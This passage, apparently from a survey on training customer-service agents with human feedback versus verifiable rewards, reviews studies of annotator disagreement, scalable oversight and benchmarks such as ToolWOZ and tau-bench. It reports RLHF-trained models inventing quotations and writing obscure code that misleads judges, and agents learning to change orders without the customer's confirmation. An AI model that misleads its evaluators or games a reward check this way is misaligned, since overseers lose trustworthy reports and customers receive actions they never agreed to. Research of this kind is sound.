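Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Disagreements over single replies partly cancel out in an average over thousands of comparisons. The agreement was also somewhat lucky, since Jha estimates that a change of annotators would alter at least one model's rank 28% of the time. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, at least one rank would change 86% of the time, and with twenty, almost always.

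Reward models learn from individual labels, so a stable ranking gives developers little assurance that the labels are good enough to train on. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the differences between annotators but did not test this. It seems likely wherever crowdworkers regularly prefer a kind of reply that experts reject, since more labels don't remove systematic errors.

Jha tested three openly available models as judges in place of human annotators. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so using a model judge still means favoring one group's judgments over the other's. Showing the same two replies in the opposite order also reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

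Jha found little sign that people disagree because the replies of modern models are so close in quality. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51% of those between models far apart in quality. This isn't decisive, because Jha measured the gap in overall quality between the models, and a good model sometimes writes a poor reply.

### Disagreement over values

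If one judge notices that the agent gave the Cambridge customer a wrong departure time and another misses it, a timetable or a few more minutes would resolve their disagreement. More time or skill won't resolve a disagreement over taste, such as when one judge wants the agent to apologize for a full restaurant and another finds apologies tiresome.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much disagreement of the second sort among three psychiatrists. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from four models to invented messages about mental health problems. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

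The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are almost unrelated. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor, and those for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The overall value was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the replies.

The usual remedy is to average several raters. If one rater has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

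$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.269$, the combined ratings of three psychiatrists have a reliability of 0.525, which matches the value in the study. It would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent reliability.

But averaging the scores of nine psychiatrists would only produce a more stable compromise. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, "and not a professional", earned a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. When this colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of those two scores, 3, represents neither view.

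The developer could end this disagreement by deciding what the agent should do. If every reply must contain the reminder, a crowdworker can check for it, and a fixed program could check almost as well. Outcome rewards also require this decision, because whoever writes the program has to choose a side. The program will then apply that choice consistently, which can make a contested standard look like a fact.

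Jafari and colleagues studied only three psychiatrists, and some of the disagreement may come from having to judge a single reply without a patient's history. They report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but in their figures disagreement was very slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. In this small sample, the psychiatrists didn't clearly disagree more about better models. The average spread between their ratings was 0.505 points for GPT-5 and 0.502 for the much weaker Llama 3.2.

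Experts can also find it hard to say what they value. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores nine experts gave to business proposals. They first adjusted the model using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made exact matches less frequent for seven of the nine experts and more frequent for one. A larger model might have used the criteria better, and the experts wrote them down only after scoring. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rubric rewards, which depend on someone writing down what makes an answer good.

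Some people may have no firm preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers choose between pairs of replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. The crowdworkers did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised the reply they had just rejected.

This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a normal labelling task records the choice before anyone can tamper with it, and some workers may have noticed the swap and said nothing. The same workers agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's public data only 56.1% of the time, compared with an earlier figure of 63% for agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its annotators.

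Weakly held choices are a problem for training if the errors concentrate on close pairs. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in the training data of two reward models. Reversing the labels of the clearest pairs preserved most of the reward signal, while reversing those of the closest pairs nearly eliminated it. This is more worrying than the earlier finding that reward models tolerate random errors in 30% of labels.

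### An experiment with misled judges

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong by any single standard, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. To measure errors, researchers need tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks to test whether RLHF makes a model better at its work or only better at convincing the people who check it.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

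The judges were 35 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

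Wen and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on human evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their judges typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

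Training made the outputs more convincing in all three setups, while correctness barely improved.

| Training setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
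| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong more often than right, so adding more of them to a majority vote would have made it less accurate. On programming, their accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%, which by the earlier scaling rule would multiply the number of labels needed by about 19. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the drop.

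The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that judges found persuasive, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the judges' own tests.

### Criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. They inspected the code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. For about 86–88% of the questions, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer them. The reward models hadn't seen the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

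Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the reward model and the language model. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original setup. They then kept the newer model and the reasoning, but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Llama 3.1 learned very little in this setup, but it also did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning may explain some of the difference in behaviour.

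The replication covers one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

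Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened texts are common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human judges who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is partly convincing, because the judges had three minutes and a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, takes about 15 minutes to read. But the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning either restriction, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

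Even at face value, the reading experiment measures the damage from rushed judgements, where people spend three minutes on a task that needs fifteen. It doesn't show that people are unable to judge strong models, because the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, and the models were far weaker than current ones. A developer could fix the problem by paying judges to spend longer, at least until the agent's work is too hard for careful experts as well.

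The programming results are also evidence about outcome rewards, because a fixed program supplied the reward. It ran two simple tests that left out most of what makes a program correct, and the model learned to mislead people in much the same way as it did with a reward model. In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded outputs for actually being correct. Correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people much less often, so a thorough check worked better than a hasty imitation of human judgement.

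### Helping the judges

Developers can give judges help with hard tasks, such as another model that points out possible mistakes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

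In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judges saw only what the debaters showed them. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having them generate several arguments and use the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues' judges became less accurate as the outputs became more convincing. The likely reason is that a debater has an opponent who gains by exposing a false claim, while the listeners in the political conversations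 heard only one side.

These experiments support the view that, with assistance, people can supervise work they couldn't easily check alone. But Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such assistance on the subtle, misleading errors that training against human approval can produce. A program can easily expose an invented quotation by comparing it with the passage, but a misleading choice of true facts would be harder to expose.

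Developers could also train a strong model on weak labels and rely on it to become more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an adjustment that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers as well as to the labels. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, so it had not copied all of the small model's mistakes.

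The method did much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which reply in a conversation people would prefer. There the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. A small model's mistakes may also differ from human ones. If a strong model can recognize what people find convincing, it can learn to predict that from human labels instead of learning what is true.

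Only one of these experiments, the one on preferred replies, used conversations, and none asked judges to assess how an agent handled a whole conversation. People judging a booking agent could often be helped by something simpler than a debate. For example, a judge with the timetable beside the transcript can see at once that the agent told the customer the wrong departure time.

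## Training experiments in simulated customer service

A human judge with a timetable can catch errors such as a wrong departure time, but someone has to pay the judge to read the transcripts. Lattimer and colleagues instead trained agents on simulated customers in ToolWOZ, and a program gave all of the reward by checking for the right tool calls.

### From MultiWOZ to ToolWOZ

Each human-written MultiWOZ conversation comes with a record of what the tourist wanted, such as a moderately priced British restaurant. Lattimer and colleagues turned these records into lists of correct tool calls, which gave them 7,849 scenarios. They trained on 926 of these and tested on 450 others.

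The search tools in ToolWOZ make guessing a bad strategy. Suppose the Cambridge customer mentions British food, and the agent searches for it without asking about price. If the database contains a British restaurant in the wrong price range, the tool returns that instead of a suitable one. The customer turns it down, and the agent has to find out why.

The simulated customer also works through her wishes in order. An agent that finds the right restaurant but never tells her about it will probably get stuck there and miss the later rewards. So although the program checks only tool calls, the agent needs some conversational skill to make all the necessary ones.

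Lattimer and colleagues chose to reward each correct call only once, so agents gain nothing by repeating it. Rewarding every successful call had led agents to make too many. They also considered scoring every turn, but that would have required costly annotation or a model judge.

### How JOSH finds a successful conversation

JOSH, short for Juxtaposed Outcomes for Simulation Harvesting, builds a tree of conversations. The simulated customer writes an opening message, and the agent produces two different turns in reply. A turn includes everything the agent does before the customer speaks again, such as a search followed by a message. The customer answers each turn separately, and the agent produces two turns in reply to each answer. After three rounds the tree reaches its limit of eight conversations, and from then on the agent produces only one turn at a time in each conversation.

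As soon as one of these conversations contains a correct call, JOSH adds that call's share to the reward and drops all the other conversations. The remaining conversation becomes the root of a new tree, and the agent starts branching again. The search ends when the agent has made every correct call or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

The restaurant half of the Cambridge errand has two goals, finding the restaurant and booking it, each worth 0.5. The customer begins by writing that she needs somewhere to eat on Monday. The search might then go as follows.

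| Round | Agent turn on the successful path | Other agent turn from the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what food and price range she wants | Searches with no details |
| 2 | Finds a moderately priced British restaurant (+0.5) | Asks which part of town she prefers |
| 3 | Asks for the time and the number of people | Tries to book without a time |
| 4 | Books a table for three on Monday at 18:30 (+0.5) | Repeats the details and asks her to confirm |

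The agent produces 12 turns in this search: two in the first round and four in the second, then two and four again after the first goal resets the tree. The table shows eight of them. JOSH doesn't use the other four, which follow turns in the right-hand column.

JOSH extracts training data by tracing back from the final booking to the customer's opening message. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to use this data, trains the agent to reproduce the four turns on the successful path. The agent can also learn from the four alternatives, which JOSH labels as bad, but JOSH excludes any alternative that also earned a reward.

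For learning from both columns, Lattimer and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. DPO needs pairs of single outputs written in the same context, and the turns in a JOSH pair can contain different numbers of outputs, for example a search plus a message against a message alone. KTO needs only an upvote or a downvote on each output. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become since training began, and let $z$ be a measure of the agent's overall drift. Leaving out optional weights, KTO maximizes

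$$\sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) \text{ for an upvote}, \qquad \sigma\big(\beta(z - r)\big) \text{ for a downvote}$$

Training therefore makes upvoted outputs more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Because $\sigma$ levels off at both ends, this effect weakens once an output's probability has changed enough.

Running the search with Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost about $0.11 per conversation, or $102 in total. Lattimer and colleagues kept only the 631 of 926 conversations (68%) in which the search reached every goal without errors. The same model fully succeeded in only 34% of the test conversations, where it had one attempt at each. Much of the difference probably comes from restarting the search after each goal, which gives the agent up to eight attempts to reach the next goal instead of requiring it to get the whole conversation right in one attempt.

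The last row of the table shows a possible drawback. Many travel desks would want the agent to confirm the details before booking, but JOSH labels the turn that does this as bad because the other turn books immediately. Lattimer and colleagues note that the search favours conversations that reach their goals early. They didn't measure whether their trained agents confirmed bookings less often.

### Weaker agents gained the most

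Lattimer and colleagues trained Llama 3 and two OpenAI models, each on conversations it had produced itself. The OpenAI models used tools either through ReAct, where the agent writes a short plan before each action and must type its tool calls in a prescribed layout, or through function calling, the models' built-in tool interface. The table shows results on ToolWOZ, where a conversation is a success only if the agent made every correct call, and on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*. Llama 3's figures are for KTO and the others are for supervised fine-tuning.

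| Agent | ToolWOZ, before and after | Failures removed | Retail tasks, before and after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), ReAct | 34%, 59% | 38% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReAct | 48%, 72% | 46% | 16.9%, 36.3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, function calling | 76%, 78% | 8% | 50.8%, 58.3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 79.1%, 81.3% | 11% | 54.4%, 58.4% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, function calling | 83.1%, 84.0% | 5% | 65.2%, 66.0% | 2% |

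GPT-4o with function calling, the strongest agent, gained the least from training. On ToolWOZ it succeeded in four more of 450 conversations, which could easily be chance. Lattimer and colleagues explain this small gain by saying the agent had little room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent failed about 35% of the retail tasks before training, and training removed only about one in 44 of those failures.

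More likely, much of what the weaker agents learned was how to write tool calls. Llama 3 made badly formatted calls in 25% of test conversations before training and in 1% after KTO. It misused a tool, for example by inventing an argument, in 40% of conversations before training and 20% after. GPT-4o-mini improved from 48% to 72% through training in the ReAct format, but it reached 76% without training when Lattimer and colleagues let it use function calling.

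Some of what the model learned went beyond layout. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama 3 reached 50% and often searched for a train by arrival time without giving the departure station. The KTO version usually included both. The bad examples may have helped, since a model that only imitates good searches gets no direct signal about which omissions matter. The KTO version's most common remaining mistake was failing to search for "chinese" food when a customer asked for "modern chinese".

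The improvement also carried over at least partly to other simulated customers. In one test, a model with access to the original human conversation told the simulated customer what to say next. Llama 3's success rate in this test was 26% before training and 38% after KTO. This 12-point gain was about half as large as the gain with the customer used in training, and switching to the new customer lowered the trained agent's success rate by 21 points. Finding out whether such gains extend to real customers would require tests with people.

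Training did little harm to performance on other tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions over several turns, Llama 3 scored 7.91 out of 10 before training and 7.92 after KTO. GPT-4o's score also barely changed. Lattimer and colleagues also found no loss on a test of predicting which replies people prefer. But these tests don't measure whether a customer would find the trained agent ruder, vaguer or more hasty than before.

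### No comparison with human feedback

Lattimer and colleagues did not train any agent on human preference labels from the same conversations. Their results show that sparse rewards can improve an agent without new human labels, but not that human labels would have worked less well. Human labels might have cost more. At Lambert's lowest estimate, $102 buys about 100 of them, while for that price the search produced several labelled turns in each of 631 conversations. However, the search's price excludes the work of building ToolWOZ and collecting the human conversations behind it.

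The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that are better than people. The strongest agent hardly improved, and Lattimer and colleagues didn't measure how well human clerks would do on the same tasks. Even an agent with a perfect ToolWOZ score would only match solutions prepared in advance.

### Sparse rewards in online training

JOSH collects conversations once, then trains on them. In online training, the agent keeps generating new conversations as it changes. Lattimer and colleagues compared JOSH with an online method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have long used for RLHF. PPO trains an additional network to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a conversation. It makes outputs that lead to more reward than predicted more likely, and it limits how far the agent can change in one update.

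With the sparse ToolWOZ reward alone, the agent's behaviour collapsed. Spreading each reward back over earlier turns didn't prevent this. Training worked only after Lattimer and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for every correctly formatted turn. Llama 3 then reached 45%, compared with 59% for JOSH with KTO.

This is weak evidence that JOSH is better than online training in general. To fit PPO onto one graphics card, Lattimer and colleagues replaced the agent's 3,000-token instructions with a 651-token version during updates. JOSH also tried several turns at each point, while PPO learned from single attempts. The collapse still shows that, at least with this algorithm and these settings, an outcome reward can be too rare for an agent to learn from even when the agent already succeeds in a third of conversations.

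Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, had the same problem on a wider range of tasks. They built eight environments in which an agent can talk to a simulated user, search for information or submit an answer. One of them, TauGym, uses tasks from *τ-bench*. Others involve planning a trip, guessing what the user is thinking of, or persuading the user to change her mind. A fixed program scores most of the tasks, but the reward in the persuasion task depends on the attitude of the model playing the user, so it isn't a verifiable reward in the usual sense.

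Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from Alibaba with GRPO on five of the environments. When they gave each turn only the reward it had earned itself, most turns got nothing and training quickly collapsed. A clarifying question in the guessing game earns no points, for example, even if it makes the right guess possible. The best results came from giving every turn in a conversation the same credit while counting early successes for more. If turn $j$ earns $r_j$, the score of the whole conversation is

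$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The eight-billion-parameter model then averaged 0.57 across all eight environments, against 0.51 when the score was a plain sum and 0.44 for GPT-4o without this training. Two more elaborate ways of dividing credit between turns brought no further improvement on average.

Before this training, Qian and colleagues had their models imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Models trained without this stage stopped improving early. Some of the final agents' ability therefore comes from GPT-4o, a stronger model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. JOSH does not require a stronger agent to imitate, although it uses GPT-4o to play the customer.

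The TauGym results again show how much the interface matters. *UserRL* kept the original *τ-bench* tasks and scoring but changed the interface. GPT-4o solved about half of the tasks through the original interface in 2024 but only 3% through the new one, where GPT-4o-mini solved 21%. The small models trained in *UserRL* solved about 20%, more than GPT-4o, but this probably reflects practice with the interface more than better customer service.

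Search can also help during online training. In *TSR*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) had agents try several actions at each turn, continue from the most promising ones, and learn from the resulting rollouts with the usual algorithms. This raised success rates by up to 15 percentage points. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single wrong push can permanently trap a box against a wall. An agent that samples whole attempts may keep making that push, but search lets it discard the push and continue from a better move.

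Djuhera and colleagues tested the method on two games and a simulated web shop, not on conversations with a user. A tree search needs to judge which unfinished attempts are more promising. ToolWOZ's separate goals make this possible, but a task with a single check at the end gives no signal until the conversation is over. The search must also be able to return to an earlier point and try something else, which is easy with a simulated customer but impossible with a real one.

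### How τ-bench and τ²-bench compute their rewards

The retail reward that Lattimer and colleagues used only for half of their tests has since become a common training signal in its own right. *τ-bench* computes it as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the database passes its check and the second is 1 if the agent's messages pass theirs. Otherwise they are 0.

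In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return of the water bottle is the only change in the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Because the check only looks for these figures in the text, the agent could pass even if it matched them to the wrong options.

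A reward like this works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the instructions don't say which card the customer wants to use, for example, she may choose differently each time, and even a good agent will sometimes fail. *τ-bench* therefore repeatedly tested and revised the customer's instructions. It ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks the model rarely or never solved.

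*τ²-bench*, which the same company, Sierra, released in 2025, added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has tools too. The agent might switch on roaming in the phone company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on her phone, so the agent has to talk her through it. Models of the time scored about 20 points higher when they controlled both sets of tools, which suggests that guiding the customer was a large part of the difficulty.

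In the phone tasks, the reward depends only on final tests of whether the phone works. Each possible fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more actions that repair it, and a test. A program combines the faults into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that no task is solved until all of them are in place. Any sequence of steps that restores the connection counts, so the tests measure success more directly than a comparison with a prepared list of calls. The designers still know how to solve every task, because they created the faults.

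*τ²-bench* allows other criteria, such as whether the agent "diagnosed the cause of the issue". A person or a model judge must decide this from a transcript, so a task scored this way would no longer have a verifiable reward.

### Customers whose sentences get lost

The customers in these experiments are unusually easy to serve because they answer every question and state every detail clearly. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the information doesn't reach the agent. They replaced some sentences in the simulated customer's replies with a marker indicating that they were inaudible. For example, if a customer asked to return a water bottle, gave the order number and requested a refund to her card, the agent might receive everything except the order number.

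Bao and colleagues hid each of the simulated customer's sentences after the opening message from the agent with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and she didn't know what the agent had missed. This makes the result easier to interpret than asking the simulator to be vague, which could also change the customer's goals. The researchers trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with two and four billion parameters, on ToolWOZ and the retail tasks of *τ²-bench*, then tested each trained agent at all three levels of masking.

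The table gives success rates for the larger model with plain GRPO.

| Training | Retail, no masking | Retail, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, no masking | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Customers without masking | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Customers with 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with outcome rewards on customers without masking improved the agent in all four tests. Its score on the retail tasks fell by 12.7 points when masking removed 40% of sentences, but it still did better than the untrained model.

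Training the agent on masked customers didn't improve its performance with them. On the retail tasks, it did slightly worse with masked customers than the agent trained without them, and on ToolWOZ the two agents performed equally well. Mixing different levels of masking or increasing the masking gradually didn't produce a reliable gain either.

The retail tests used only 34 tasks, so a difference of two points is weak evidence. The conclusion about the smaller model on ToolWOZ is also less certain than it looks. When Bao and colleagues repeated the masked training with revised settings and used separate tasks to choose the best stage of training, plain GRPO scored 72.0% with masked customers, up from 62.1%. They did not repeat the unmasked training this way, so its score of 63.7% can't be fairly compared with the new masked score.

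Failing to ask for missing details seems to explain few of the agents' failures. When Bao and colleagues instructed the agents to ask customers to repeat themselves, the agents asked five times as often after a masked reply, but their success rates barely changed. In another test, the researchers copied 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important and continued them in different ways. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11 points. Having the agent ask the customer to repeat it once at that point raised the reward by 4.5 points, and having it ask after every masked reply raised it by 1.3.

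Bao and colleagues later found that 45 of the 150 cases were mislabelled. In the other 105, a single request recovered about a quarter of the loss. So asking a question helps somewhat if it is well timed, but asking indiscriminately hardly helps.

Rewarding such questions directly, with a bonus of 0.1, changed neither the agent's behaviour nor its success rate. The bonus gave a different signal from the task's own in only 2% to 7% of the groups of rollouts.

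### Credit for turns in the same situation

Masking probably worsens the credit assignment problem, because a conversation can now fail through bad luck. Bao and colleagues propose state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), which also compares turns made in similar situations.

Before each action, the agent writes a note that the customer can't see. The note records what the task requires, which details are still missing and what the last tool calls returned. A program reduces the note to a short description, such as "booking a restaurant; area, food and number of people known; last search successful". When turns from at least three rollouts of the same task share a description, STAGPO compares how those rollouts continued from those turns.

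If a rollout ends with reward $R$ after $T$ turns, the turn at position $t$ gets the value

$$G = 0.95^{\,T-t} R$$

so quick successes are worth more than slow ones. STAGPO subtracts the average value of the turns in the same situation, divides by the standard deviation of the task's rewards, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and GRPO gives every success +1 and every failure −1. In three of the rollouts, the agent at some point knows the area, the food and the number of people but not the day. In two of these, it asks for the day and succeeds three and five turns later, which gives values of 0.86 and 0.77. In the third, it tries to book without a day and eventually fails, so the value is 0. The average of the three values is 0.54.

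The two questions end up with total credit of about +1.63 and +1.46, and the premature booking gets −2.09. Turns that don't match any others keep their original +1 or −1. The comparison adds information about a single decision without requiring a person or a model judge to rate it.

With masked training on ToolWOZ, STAGPO brought the smaller model to 76.8% with masked customers, 4.8 points above plain GRPO. The larger model reached 81.5%, 6.7 points above plain GRPO, though from a single training run. STAGPO agents had first imitated 33 of their own successful conversations. This doesn't explain the gain, because plain GRPO did worse after the same preparation, reaching 62.5% with the smaller model. Making the agent write the notes without using them to group turns didn't help either.

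Better credit assignment explains more of the improvement than practice with masked customers does. The larger model still reached 80.8% with masked customers after training with STAGPO only on unmasked ones. Training on masked customers added less than a point for the larger model and about four points for the smaller one.

The retail results are harder to interpret. With the smaller model, STAGPO beat plain GRPO by 16.6 points, but the GRPO agent scored lower than the untrained model. STAGPO also used a different reward on these tasks, which gave partial credit for correct database changes and penalized tool errors. With the larger model, the gain was 3.5 points on 24 test tasks.

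Bao and colleagues also tested *UserRL*'s method. When customers' replies arrived in full, it matched or slightly beat plain GRPO on ToolWOZ, but with 40% of sentences masked, it was 14 to 16 points worse. Rewarding early success may work poorly when some conversations take longer only because the customer has to repeat herself.

### Agents that stop waiting for a yes

Under the retail policy, agents must get the customer's confirmation before changing an order. *τ-bench* warned in 2024 that its reward doesn't enforce this, since an agent can return an item without asking and still leave the database in the correct state.

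Bao and colleagues found that the model learned to use this gap during training. In cases where the customer had confirmed an action but masking had removed her "yes", the untrained four-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After GRPO training with customers who were always audible, it went ahead 78% of the time.

In training, the simulated customer nearly always wants the action in the answer key. An agent that acts without waiting for her answer usually loses no reward and may finish sooner, so training does little to make it keep waiting. If a real customer said no or misunderstood what she was agreeing to, such an agent would place an order she didn't want.

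This is a clear example of reward hacking with a verifiable reward, and someone hired at fairly low cost could have noticed it by reading a few transcripts. Developers could repair the check by having it fail any conversation in which the agent changes an order before receiving a "yes". Simulating some customers who refuse would also help, because the agent would then lose reward by going ahead without an answer.

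### Current scores and faulty answer keys

Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail*, a university leaderboard, ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first in 2025 with 72%. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a score tracker, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the phone-support tasks in 2025, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

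These figures come from different test setups, so small differences between them mean little. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* ranks phone-support results under the name of the original benchmark, which had no such tasks. But the overall rise is far too large for differences in setup to explain. Published scores don't show how much of the rise came from outcome rewards, because commercial developers combine many kinds of training.

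An average can also hide unreliable behaviour. *τ-bench* therefore reports the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ attempts. If an agent solves a task $c$ times in $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In 2024, GPT-4o completed the retail tasks 61% of the time on average when given one attempt, but succeeded on all eight of eight attempts less than 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, because $0.61^8 \approx 0.02$. So GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

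As agents approach a perfect score, errors in the answer keys matter more. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The others had problems such as wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions, or answers that break the airline's rules, for example by cancelling a flight that agents are not allowed to cancel. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a later release of *τ²-bench* with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks.

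A faulty answer key does more damage in training than in testing. It lowers a good agent's test score by a fixed amount, but in training it rewards breaking the rule and penalizes following it, and the agent may apply that lesson to other customers. Finding such keys took outside audits and contributions from several companies, even though the benchmark has fewer than 200 airline and retail tasks. Commercial training sets are much larger, and fewer people can inspect them.

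In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-bench*, a further version with harder tasks. It adds a bank whose policies fill 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones before it can act. The best model at release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and only about 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents. The reward again comes from a database comparison, and with success rates this low, outcome rewards still have room to improve agents on such tasks.

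## Training experiments in negotiation and other dialogue games

A game can be scored from its rules alone, whereas a customer-service benchmark needs an answer key. The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game, even one that no person could have played, so the score stays exact however strong the players get. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, and DeepMind's Go programs kept getting stronger this way long after they passed human level. If the same method worked for conversation, developers could train agents beyond human level without human feedback. Negotiation games are a natural place to try this because an agent has to talk to its partner to score.

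### What self-play guarantees

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $u(p,q)$ be the first player's average score when the players use strategies $p$ and $q$. The minimax theorem, a classic result in game theory, states that

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\, u(p,q) \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, u(p,q) \;=\; v$$

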